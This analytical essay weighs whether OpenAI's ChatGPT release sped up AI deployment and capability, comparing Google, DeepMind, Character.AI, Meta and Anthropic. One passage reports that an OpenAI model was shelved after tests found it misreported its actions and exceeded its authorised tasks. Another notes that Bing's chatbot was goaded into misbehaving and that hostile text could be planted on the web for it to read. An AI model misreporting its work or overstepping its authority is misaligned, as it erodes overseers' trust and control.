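Pichai has given the most specific estimate for Google. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, he said that Google had already conceived the product in LaMDA, and that in an alternate history "Google probably shipped that nine months later or something like that."

He did not say when the nine months started. He had just mentioned Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA, which became public in June 2022. Nine months after that is March 2023, when Google opened Bard. That would mean ChatGPT did not hurry Google at all, which is hard to believe because Google had reorganised its AI teams in response to it. I think he more likely meant nine months after ChatGPT's release, which is the end of August 2023. In October 2025, NDTV reported, he had spoken only of a few months.

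Either way, Pichai was guessing more than three years later, and he would like the gap to look small. Parts of the same answer suggest a longer wait. He said that Google had no complete version of LaMDA trained with RLHF, and that the one he saw was too toxic to release. He also thought OpenAI might have had a signal that Google was missing, through its work with GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. He suggested that the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and later GPT-4 were easier to see in coding than in ordinary language. Without that signal or ChatGPT, Google would have had less reason to do the tuning LaMDA lacked. In 2023 a Google spokesman was still stressing the big gap between a research prototype and a product that is safe for daily use, according to Fox Business.

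DeepMind's plans were less definite. In an interview published by Time in January 2023, Hassabis said that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow that year. Only invited users would have had access, so the public would still have had to wait. DeepMind wanted more time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. Hassabis was speaking after ChatGPT's release, so his remark doesn't show that DeepMind had meant to open Sparrow anyway. He also urged competitors to be more careful.

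DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public. If it had run a private test in mid-2023 and allowed six months to act on the results, a public version would have arrived around the end of that year. Even then, it would have been a chatbot built mainly to answer factual questions.

### Character.AI

Shazeer and De Freitas opened Character.AI to the public on 16 September 2022, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. That was about ten months after they incorporated the company and eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

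Anyone who registered with Character.AI could talk to imitations of Donald Trump, Albert Einstein or Sherlock Holmes, or create their own character. Tiku (2022) reported in *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* that there were hundreds of thousands of user interactions in the first three weeks. The company warned users at the top of every chat that everything the characters said was made up. The imitation Trump said there had been reports of possible voter fraud and that he had wanted an investigation. Google had feared this sort of output from a chatbot with its name on it, but Character.AI stayed in operation despite it.

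Few people noticed the launch. The company's Twitter announcement got about 380 likes in five months, while ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days. Each user could account for dozens of interactions, so the two audiences differed in size by far more than these figures do.

Character.AI's founders had also wanted a more practical product. The Decoder lists travel planning, programming advice and language tutoring among the original purposes of the company's chatbots, and people soon used ChatGPT for all three. Character.AI's users steered the service towards fictional companions, including romantic ones. It later grew to about five million users and more than 200 million visits a month, but ChatGPT had made chatbots famous by then, so it is hard to tell how far the company would have got without it.

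### Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 for adults in the United States. It had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, and could search the web and remember earlier parts of a conversation. Like its predecessors, it was meant to talk about any subject. Meta asked users to rate its replies to help improve it. Within days, reporters had got it to criticise Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to claim that Trump was still president. Meta left the site open, but most people forgot about it.

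Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters that Meta had trained on tens of millions of scientific papers and other reference texts, did worse. On 15 November 2022 Meta opened a demonstration in which anyone could ask it for a summary of research, an encyclopedia article or scientific code. Scientists quickly showed that it invented papers, attributed them to real researchers and wrote confident articles on absurd subjects, such as the history of bears in space. Meta withdrew the demonstration within three days but left the model available to download.

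ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica and also made things up, so false statements alone don't explain Galactica's reception. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientific writing, where invented references do the most harm. OpenAI published a list of ChatGPT's faults and invited people to try it on anything, so a user who caught an error could still get a good birthday poem from it.

### Claude

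Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was probably the nearest equivalent to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the first version to spring 2022 and says the company chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training it and made this decision in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Both dates could be right if Anthropic kept training the first version for some months.

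According to Perrigo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, found Claude far more powerful than anything he had seen before. He was judging his own company's product, and outsiders did not test the 2022 version in public. But his opinion is believable because voters in Chatbot Arena preferred Claude-v1 to GPT-3.5-turbo in June 2023, although Anthropic had had a year to improve Claude by then.

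Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic had feared starting "an arms race" that would leave too little time to make such systems safe, NDTV reports. He told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but "not totally clear-cut". The story makes Anthropic look good, since the company presents itself as the careful one. Anthropic had published the main facts by March 2023, when it was still a small competitor with a lot to gain from publicity. A firm of about 50 people might have struggled to run a free service for millions anyway, while OpenAI could use Microsoft's cloud.

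Claude shows that the public could have had such a chatbot before ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence that they would soon have had one without OpenAI. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. ChatGPT had done much to narrow that gap. Some people who follow AI safety suspect that word of Claude reached OpenAI and hurried ChatGPT along. If they are right, Anthropic gained little time by holding Claude back, but this is conjecture.

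### Why none of them had ChatGPT's effect

The table compares what the public could use before ChatGPT with ChatGPT itself.

| System | Who could use it before December 2022 | Price | What the company offered it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models on OpenAI's API | Developers | Paid by use | Building other software |
| BlenderBot 3 | Adults in the United States | Free | Conversation, as a research project |
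| Character.AI | Anyone who registered | Free | Conversation with characters |
| Galactica | Anyone, for up to three days | Free | Scientific writing |
| Claude | Anthropic's staff and chosen testers | – | Safety research |
| ChatGPT | Anyone who registered in a supported country | Free | Almost any request |

A free chat window cannot fully explain ChatGPT's success, because Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI also had one.

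A capable model was not enough to attract the public. Developers had been paying for a GPT-3.5 model since the spring of 2022, but most of the public had never heard of it. Weak ability probably did hold back BlenderBot 3. Meta had built it for conversation, and it was a poor choice for writing a cover letter or fixing a program. Character.AI's founders had tuned LaMDA for conversation, so their new chatbot may well have shared LaMDA's weakness at such tasks, but no good test compares its first version with ChatGPT on them.

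Presentation mattered for Character.AI and Galactica. A person who opens a page of celebrities will chat with a celebrity, even if the model can also plan a holiday. OpenAI's plain window suggested no particular use, and people shared whatever they had got it to do. Marketing had little to do with ChatGPT's success. Elad Gil, an investor co-hosting the *Cheeky Pint* interview, recalled "a little bit of a buried launch", and Collison said the success had clearly surprised OpenAI.

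I think ChatGPT's advantage came mainly from putting a model that OpenAI had tuned on ordinary people's requests into a free, general chat window. Any company could have copied the window in a few weeks, but the tuning took human data and some idea of what people would ask for. Outside OpenAI, only Anthropic seems to have had an assistant tuned this way by autumn 2022. So the delay without OpenAI depends on how long others would have taken to do the tuning, and whether they would then have released the result to everyone.

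### Rivals that depended on OpenAI

All of these companies made their plans after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Without OpenAI, some of the companies would have been different and others would not have existed.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that would have been lost without OpenAI. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president for research. Perrigo reports that Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 to found Anthropic, and that seven more OpenAI staff joined soon after. According to Anthropic, members of its founding team led the work on GPT-3. The same people might have built a similar model elsewhere, perhaps at Google, where it would have been subject to Google's rules on release.

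OpenAI's influence on Meta's chatbot was less obvious. Meta built BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, a model it had designed to match GPT-3 and share with researchers. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on DeepMind's Sparrow, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI in 2017. Character.AI depended on OpenAI least. De Freitas had begun his chatbot at Google before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and Google's refusals drove him and Shazeer to start a company.

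The number of independent companies matters a lot for the delay, even if each one is slow. Suppose n companies each have the same chance h of launching a ChatGPT-like assistant in any month, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one launches within m months is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^(n × m)

With five companies, each given an invented 2% chance per month, P is 70% after a year and passes 50% in the seventh month. With two companies, P is 38% after a year and passes 50% in the eighteenth month.

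But the companies did not decide independently. Anthropic was willing to release Claude once others had narrowed the gap, and Pichai has said that ChatGPT changed what people would accept. Both companies were more willing to go second than first. If every able company had waited for another to move, the public could have waited much longer than the formula suggests, until a company that needed customers or cared less about its reputation went first.

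### A short, a middle and a long estimate

The delay depends heavily on how much of OpenAI's work one assumes never happened. The table gives my estimates of how long after 30 November 2022 the public would have waited for a free general assistant about as good as the first ChatGPT.

| Estimate | Delay | When the public gets it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 to 6 months | March to May 2023 | OpenAI skips the November release but carries on with its other plans |
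| Middle | 9 to 15 months | September 2023 to February 2024 | OpenAI sells models to developers but never opens an assistant to the public, and no one else has a code red |
| Long | 2 to 3 years | Late 2024 to late 2025 | OpenAI never builds the GPT models at all |

The short estimate rests on GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and launched the following March. OpenAI would probably have wanted to offer the model to the public in some kind of chat window even without releasing ChatGPT first. If so, ChatGPT brought public access forward by only a few months. The estimate could be too short, because OpenAI might have kept selling only to developers if it had never seen how many other people wanted a chatbot.

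I base the middle estimate on Google's actual speed, which is a better guide than Pichai's nine months. After more than six months of emergency work, Google had still not matched GPT-3.5-turbo in users' opinion. If it had worked at between half and two-thirds of that pace, six months of work would have taken nine to twelve months, and I have allowed a few more for the arguments over release. Meta or Anthropic might have got there sooner, because Meta had shown with BlenderBot 3 that it could put up with embarrassment, and Anthropic needed money to train larger models. I therefore don't go beyond fifteen months, even though the cautious companies might have waited for each other.

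The long estimate is the least certain because it depends on how much OpenAI's research sped up the other companies' models, as well as on their release plans. It leaves out Anthropic, the model that Meta copied, and the business that first showed people would pay for such a system. It still includes Google and the founders of Character.AI, with LaMDA already built or under way.

A good objection to a longer estimate is that Character.AI's users would have asked for more than conversation, and some would have tried to get its characters to write their homework. The company could have read these requests, which would have given it the kind of evidence that OpenAI got from its API customers and a strong reason to tune its model for such tasks. It would still have needed time to notice the demand, pay people to write and rank answers, and train a model good enough to keep users who wanted help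 with work. Two or three years seems enough for that, given that two former Google researchers had started the company and opened its chatbot to the public in ten months.

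## Did OpenAI speed up capability, or only deployment?

The estimates of how long the public would have waited concern only deployment. Even with a longer wait, the best model in any laboratory could have been just as good at every date, with fewer people able to use it. Hassabis gave a similar account of 2022 when he told the YouTuber Cleo Abram that every major lab had equivalent systems and that OpenAI shipped first.

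### The argument that only deployment changed

The argument has five steps:

1. By April 2022 Google had PaLM, a base model about as good as the one OpenAI used for ChatGPT.
2. By September 2022 Google and DeepMind had published work on the methods that turn a base model into an assistant, including instruction tuning and RLHF. These methods need little compute.
3. A company that has the base model and the methods has the capability, even if it has not yet put them together.
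4. So the capability already existed outside OpenAI when OpenAI released ChatGPT.
5. ChatGPT therefore changed who could use the capability, and not when it existed.

Step 3 is doubtful, because Google had not put the parts together, but the conclusion holds without it. OpenAI had the capability before 30 November 2022, since the models behind ChatGPT were already running on its servers, and opening a chat window to the public doesn't change what a finished model can do. A company can also build a model and not release it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model built to do more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI shelved the release after internal tests found that the model misreported some of its actions and exceeded its authorised tasks.

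The argument is almost impossible to rebut if it covers only the release of ChatGPT and the models that existed that day. But people who ask whether OpenAI sped up AI are usually also asking about GPT-3, RLHF, GPT-4 and the models that came afterwards. The argument is much weaker there, mainly because of four objections.

### GPT-4 and the sixteen months

PaLM matched GPT-3.5, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much better model, in August 2022. Google first claimed to have caught up 16 months later, in December 2023, when it announced Gemini Ultra, the largest version of Gemini. If no one else reached GPT-4's level before then, OpenAI brought that capability forward by more than a year.

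The 16-month figure may be too high, because it measures the time from the end of training for OpenAI's model to the announcement of Google's Gemini Ultra. Google must have finished training Gemini Ultra some time before announcing it. If it finished d months before the announcement, OpenAI's lead was 16 − d months.

| Months between Google finishing training and announcing | When Google finished training | OpenAI's lead |
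|---|---|---|
| 0 | December 2023 | 16 months |
| 3 | September 2023 | 13 months |
| 7, as OpenAI took with GPT-4 | May 2023 | 9 months |

The last row gives the same gap as the two announcements, in March and December 2023. That probably understates OpenAI's lead, because Google formed the merged laboratory that built Gemini only in late April 2023, and a team that new is unlikely to have finished its largest model within weeks. A lead of about 13 months seems a fair guess.

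The 13-month lead may also understate what OpenAI changed, because Google spent most of those months racing to catch up. About four of them came before ChatGPT's release and nine after it. If Google had never had its code red and had worked at half to two-thirds of its actual speed, the range I assumed for its assistant, the nine months would have become 13.5 to 18, and the lead 17.5 to 22 months.

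These calculations are based on the assumption that only Google could have caught up with OpenAI. Anthropic was closer than Google for much of 2023, and that June, Chatbot Arena voters put Claude-v1 only 49 points behind GPT-4. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so its progress is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed.

Someone who believes that OpenAI changed only deployment could reply that its lead came from training GPT-4, not from releasing ChatGPT, which happened three months after GPT-4 was finished. This is correct, but accepting it means accepting that OpenAI's work as a whole sped up capability for a time. They could also reply that GPT-4 came mostly from spending more on compute, which Google could have done at any time.

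Money was not all of it. OpenAI explains that a developer can't adjust a very large training run by trial and error, so it spent much of the GPT-4 project making small runs predict large ones. Besides the model's loss, it forecast how often GPT-4 would write a correct program, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast used this relationship:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

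Here E is the average over a set of programming problems, C is training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. As compute grows, the quantity on the left shrinks towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100%. If the quantity falls from 1.5 to 0.75, a typical pass rate rises from about 22% to about 47%. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for every group except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

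A company that can forecast like this can spend a very large sum on one model with some confidence in the result. Google had some ability to do this too, since by March 2022 DeepMind had its own equation for predicting loss. It is harder to say when Google would have chosen to spend the money.

### Did Google scale up because of GPT-3?

Google announced PaLM almost two years after GPT-3, but the argument's first step treats PaLM as something Google did on its own. If GPT-3 persuaded Google to build very large models, then OpenAI was partly responsible for the capability that the argument uses to show OpenAI was unnecessary.

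The best-known statement of this view from the time is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in which the independent writer Gwern Branwen discussed GPT-3 in the months after its announcement in 2020. The hypothesis is that simple neural networks will become more and more intelligent if developers make them larger and train them on more data with more compute, without needing new ideas for each ability. Gwern admitted that he had doubted it and had taken the results of several earlier models, including Meena, as a sign that the gains from size were running out. The gains continued with GPT-3, which was far larger.

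OpenAI researchers had also published a formula for what further compute would buy. Gwern used it to look ahead:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. A model with a thousand times the compute would have a loss of about 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute reliably cuts the loss, but only by about 10%, because the exponent is small. Gwern argued that such a model was worth training because nobody knew what new abilities a loss of 1.24 would bring.

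Google had the hardware, budget and people to do this. Gwern argues that it had not done so because its researchers "lack a vision". In his view, Google Brain was too practical, and looked into very large models mainly when it could see a use for them in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind thought general intelligence would require finding the right algorithms one at a time, with neuroscience as a guide. Each algorithm could then be made larger, but size alone would not be enough. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it could not beat DeepMind at DeepMind's approach and had little to lose by betting on size.

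Gwern pointed out that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, no other organisation had published an ordinary model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG. That model had 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-3. Gwern doubted that many organisations would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, which set off the American space programme.

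Cost was not the obstacle. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay written in response to GPT-3, estimated that the model took $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. It put the yearly budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft at about $20 billion each for research and another $20 billion each for capital spending. On those figures, GPT-3's compute would have cost about one eight-thousandth of Google's yearly research and capital spending, and a model a hundred times larger, at $1 billion, about 2.5%. The essay suggested that a company might well spend that much right away, and disagreed with Gwern on this point.

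Both were partly right. By May 2022 Gwern had completely changed the description of Google and DeepMind, writing in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the two were now "prioritizing scaling" and listing LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM among the results. But even PaLM, the largest, used only eight times GPT-3's compute, far short of a hundred times.

The order of events fits the idea that GPT-3 prompted the change. Google's largest conversational model had 2.6 billion parameters in January 2020 and 137 billion by the time Google described LaMDA in detail. Brin and Shazeer, who knew the company from inside, later admitted that Google was slow to see the opportunity. This agrees with Gwern's view, which he based on Google's papers and researchers' tweets.

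GPT-3 could have helped Google in a second way, even if Google's leaders were already interested. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. GPT-3 gave Google that sort of knowledge about large language models. DeepMind's Chinchilla research also started from OpenAI's results, correcting its researchers' advice about how to divide compute between model size and training text.

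However, there is evidence that Google was ahead before GPT-3. It had invented the Transformer, and its Meena results, four months before GPT-3, had given it its own reason to build larger models.

Microsoft also thought Google was ahead. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI, as Confino (2024) reported in Fortune. Scott had at first been "highly dismissive", but became "very, very worried" after looking into the "capability gaps" between Google and Microsoft in training models (Quartz). He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale" and that Gmail's sentence completion was "getting scarily good", according to Business Insider (2024). Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership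 was born from Google envy* attributes Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI to this alarm.

The US Justice Department released the email, heavily redacted, in the spring of 2024 as part of its antitrust case against Google. The email partly reverses the objection. OpenAI may have spurred Google to build large models, but fear of Google had already led Microsoft to pay for OpenAI's models, including GPT-3.

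Scott's email is weaker evidence that Google would have built a GPT-3 by itself. Scott was comparing Google with Microsoft, not OpenAI, and he had a reason to make Google look strong because he was explaining to his superiors why they should take the subject seriously. He was also worried about Google's machines and its skill in using them, which Gwern never denied Google had. The email and Gwern's essay are compatible if Google had the means to train a very large language model in 2019 but nobody with enough authority wanted to.

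I think GPT-3 brought Google's large models forward, probably by a year or so, though the record is too thin for a proper estimate. Meena's results also suggested that larger models perform better, and a company with Google's budget would have built them eventually. But going from Meena's 2.6 billion parameters to LaMDA's 137 billion was a large step to take without having seen a model of that size work.

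### What the release did to Google's later models

Even if ChatGPT did not advance capability in November 2022, it could have led to more capable models a year or two later. A successful release brings in money, puts pressure on competitors and gives a company data about what users want. All three could have sped up Google's next models.

The pressure is easiest to document. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepMind CEO Called It Wartime When ChatGPT Hit 100 Million Users* (2026) recounts that Hassabis told the author Sebastian Mallaby "This is wartime" at the end of April 2023, days after Google put him in charge of its merged AI laboratories. Stanford GSB (2026) reported that in June 2026 he was still speaking of "the most ferocious competitive environment" and worrying about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs. He told Abram that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer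 and use it for scientific breakthroughs. This account benefits Hassabis because it presents Google's haste as forced on it. But he made the April 2023 remark while he was making the decisions, and it matches what Google did.

Google also moved researchers from other kinds of AI to language models. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network trained on many different tasks. Gwern expected a larger version to handle robotics, coding, conversation and games. In a later note, Gwern blamed ChatGPT for its absence, writing that Pichai ordered the merger and told DeepMind to concentrate on Gemini, which ended the research on Gato, and that similar work had only recently resumed. Gwern has no inside knowledge of DeepMind's plans, so the connection is an inference. If it is right, ChatGPT sped up Google's language models partly by diverting effort from a different route to general AI, and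 its net effect on capability was smaller than its effect on chatbots.

User data probably mattered more for tuning than for raw ability. Google collected complaints from its own employees, and then Bard users' choices between drafts, which is the kind of information it had lacked for LaMDA. Such data helps a model answer the way people would like, but does little for pre-training a larger base model.

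Google has sharply increased its spending on AI infrastructure, and by 2026 Pichai was defending a $180 billion bet. Some of the increase is a response to ChatGPT, but much of it must be a response to later improvements in models and to demand from paying customers. Google's accounts don't show how much is due to ChatGPT.

A good reply to this objection is that something else would soon have alarmed Google if ChatGPT had not. OpenAI launched GPT-4 just 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same code red, ChatGPT started it 104 days sooner. If Google would otherwise have worked at half to two-thirds of its code-red speed during that time, it gained 35 to 52 days of progress, or five to seven weeks. That is a real but small speed-up of Google's later models.

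The reply depends on GPT-4 having the same effect, which is not certain. Gwern thinks nobody can predict such moments, because ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them. GPT-4 might have done it, or the personality of Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. If it had taken Claude 3, the code red would have come 15 months later, and by the same arithmetic Google would have lost five to seven and a half months. One of Gwern's own wrong predictions also gives some support to the case for a large effect. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, Gwern predicted that the big companies would be "too terrified of PR" to let the public use their models directly, and later called this the most important wrong prediction in the essay. It shows that a well-informed observer expected Google to go on as it was.

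### A model that nobody can direct

The remaining objection is to the argument's third step, that having the parts amounts to having the capability. Most people could not have got much out of PaLM because it continued text, and its good test scores came from researchers who knew how to write prompts with worked examples. On this view, tuning is part of capability because an able model is of little use if nobody can direct it, and Google did not have ChatGPT's capability until it had tuned a model as well as OpenAI had.

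How much this matters depends on how hard the tuning was, and one of the people who developed it thinks it was not very important. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later ran the team responsible for it. He wrote in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, that other tricks could fix many of the obvious problems, and that someone was bound to use RLHF as it became more valuable.

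A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver disagreed, arguing that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said that between the two releases no capability-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was much more capable than GPT-3 to begin with. He attributed ChatGPT's success to other factors than RLHF: OpenAI had trained it to talk to users directly and made it easy to try, and the public had not noticed how good such models had become. He expected that OpenAI would have had much the same success by training the model only on well-written conversations.

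Oliver's claim about other laboratories is not quite right, because DeepMind had trained Sparrow with RLHF by September 2022. But Sparrow, Alphabet's best counterexample, partly supports his point because it owed something to OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had started the larger OpenAI team that fine-tuned language models, and that team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind.

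Christiano's history of the project also shows roughly how long RLHF took to develop. He and a colleague tried it on an older type of language model in mid-2017, but the result did not look promising enough to continue. He had planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018, and later called his timetable about two and a half times too optimistic. The team then polished the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and a separate group turned it into InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022. A second company could go faster by reading the papers, but it would still have to build the software and find the raters.

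A month after the post, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was a rough test of whether RLHF was needed. Users who called the bot by its internal name, Sydney, soon got it to behave badly. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it for some months on example conversations without OpenAI's RLHF system, and Oliver took its behaviour as proof that training without RLHF gave an "economically unviable" product (Christiano's post, in the comments). If both were right, Google's assistants of 2022 would probably have had the same problem, because LaMDA had only supervised tuning and filters.

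This is not a clean test, because the account of how Microsoft trained the bot was a guess. The bot also had a search tool, so hostile users could plant text on the web for it to find. Microsoft kept the product going, so "unviable" was too strong. The same discussion contains a better argument for RLHF, which is that average scores on polite test questions reveal little about how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it say something shocking. A company with a reputation to protect cares about that behavior.

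In the earlier invented example of the formula V > p × L, a 10% chance of a scandal was enough to stop the larger company from releasing its chatbot, but not the startup. If RLHF cuts that chance to 1%, the larger company's expected loss falls from $5 billion to $500 million. This is less than the $1 billion that the release is worth, so the larger company should release too. Better tuning could therefore have mattered more to Google than to OpenAI, and Google's lack of it was both a gap in capability and a reason not to deploy.

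Christiano and Oliver disagree less than they seem to, because they partly mean different things by "capability". A researcher who wrote careful prompts could already get PaLM to do most of what GPT-3.5 could, outside programming. OpenAI's finding that RLHF left GPT-4's exam results unchanged on average supports this use of the word. But Google had nothing as good as ChatGPT for an office worker who types a request and expects a usable answer, and would not have had it for some months. OpenAI therefore brought forward this second kind of capability by roughly the time Google needed to collect data and tune a model. Google's experience with PaLM 2 suggests that this was more than half a year, even in a hurry.

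### Weeks, according to Christiano and his critic

Christiano and Oliver also tried to estimate the whole effect of ChatGPT, measured by how much sooner very powerful AI would arrive, not by how much sooner the world had a good chatbot.

Oliver began by modelling ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it varied by about 50% between years, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. These guesses implied that new products could shift investment by $50 billion to $125 billion a year, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount. He thought this share was reasonable because ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product of the period.

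Christiano had objected to the $10 billion figure as a measure of investment in OpenAI, but he was willing to accept it as a rise of 2% to 5% in a much larger total. He guessed that such a rise would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was aimed much more directly at general AI than most investment, and so counted for three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race between companies.

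Another commenter thought the totals were inflated. He estimated that a company investing $50 billion would have to hire about 55,000 people, assuming salaries of $300,000 and twice as much spending on equipment as on pay. He put the largest technology companies at only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each, and would have guessed $50 billion for all of them together.

Every figure in this exchange is a guess, and both men made theirs within weeks of the release, when Google had barely begun to respond. Christiano was also defending his own work. He estimated that his research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days, which matches the "few days" he gives. His critic had reason to choose a high number, but arrived at no more than four months. If GPT-4 would have alarmed Google anyway, Google gained weeks, which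 is in the same range.

Christiano has another reason to think the lasting effect was small. He argues that if companies avoid making their models useful, people underestimate what the models can do. Progress is slower until people notice their mistake, then faster and more abrupt as the delayed investment arrives, from a lower starting point. He would rather developers were already spending $10 billion than $1 billion to train the first transformative systems, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump. OpenAI has defended releasing its models gradually on similar grounds, arguing that people and institutions need time to get used to each one before a stronger one arrives.

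The cost figures from 2020 support part of this argument. A company that can afford a model a hundred times larger for 2.5% of a year's spending can catch up very quickly after a delay. But it can't hire tens of thousands of specialists or build data centres overnight, so it would not recover all of the lost time. The argument also assumes that the public's realisation was coming soon anyway. If Google and Anthropic had kept their chatbots private for years, each waiting for the other, the delay would have been long and the later catching up more sudden. Oliver worried more about bringing Google and Microsoft into an open race than about the lost weeks, because he thought it added large, less careful companies and would make regulation harder. Hassabis, who now runs one of the competitors, is himself asking for "smart regulation".

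### If DeepMind counts as a safety lab

So far this section has counted DeepMind as part of Google, and so as part of what would have existed without OpenAI. Some people ask instead whether laboratories that set out to make AI safe have ended up speeding it up, usually citing OpenAI and Anthropic. There is a fair case for adding DeepMind. Hassabis urged competitors to be more careful in January 2023, he says he wanted to keep AI in the laboratory for longer, and DeepMind built Sparrow around rules for preventing harm and never released it to the public. The case against is that Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and that DeepMind built some of the strongest models of the period, although OpenAI also built some of the strongest models, with Microsoft's funding.

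Google's purchase of DeepMind also helped lead to OpenAI, according to Fortune, by inspiring Elon Musk and Sam Altman to join forces. If DeepMind counts as a safety lab, then safety labs are responsible for a longer chain of events, and a Google without them would also have lacked DeepMind.

| What one imagines away | What Google would still have had in late 2022 | Did it speed up capability? |
|---|---|---|
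| The release of ChatGPT | Everything it actually had | Not at the time, and later by weeks or months |
| All of OpenAI | The Transformer, Meena, and large models that might have come later; DeepMind's research, with less experience of RLHF | Yes, probably by one to two years at GPT-4's level |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | The Transformer, Meena and FLAN, and large models that might have come later; no Chinchilla and no Sparrow | Yes, and by more |

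In the last case, much of the second step in the argument that only deployment changed no longer holds. Google Research had instruction tuning and LaMDA's classifiers, but DeepMind did all of Alphabet's published RLHF work on chatbots. DeepMind also found that PaLM was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on, a result that let any laboratory get a better model from the same compute.

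The 16-month calculation also no longer holds, because a merged laboratory under Hassabis built Gemini. Google's best model without that laboratory was PaLM 2, which Chatbot Arena voters ranked below GPT-3.5-turbo. Without DeepMind, Google would have had to get from PaLM 2 to GPT-4's level alone, which would probably have taken longer.
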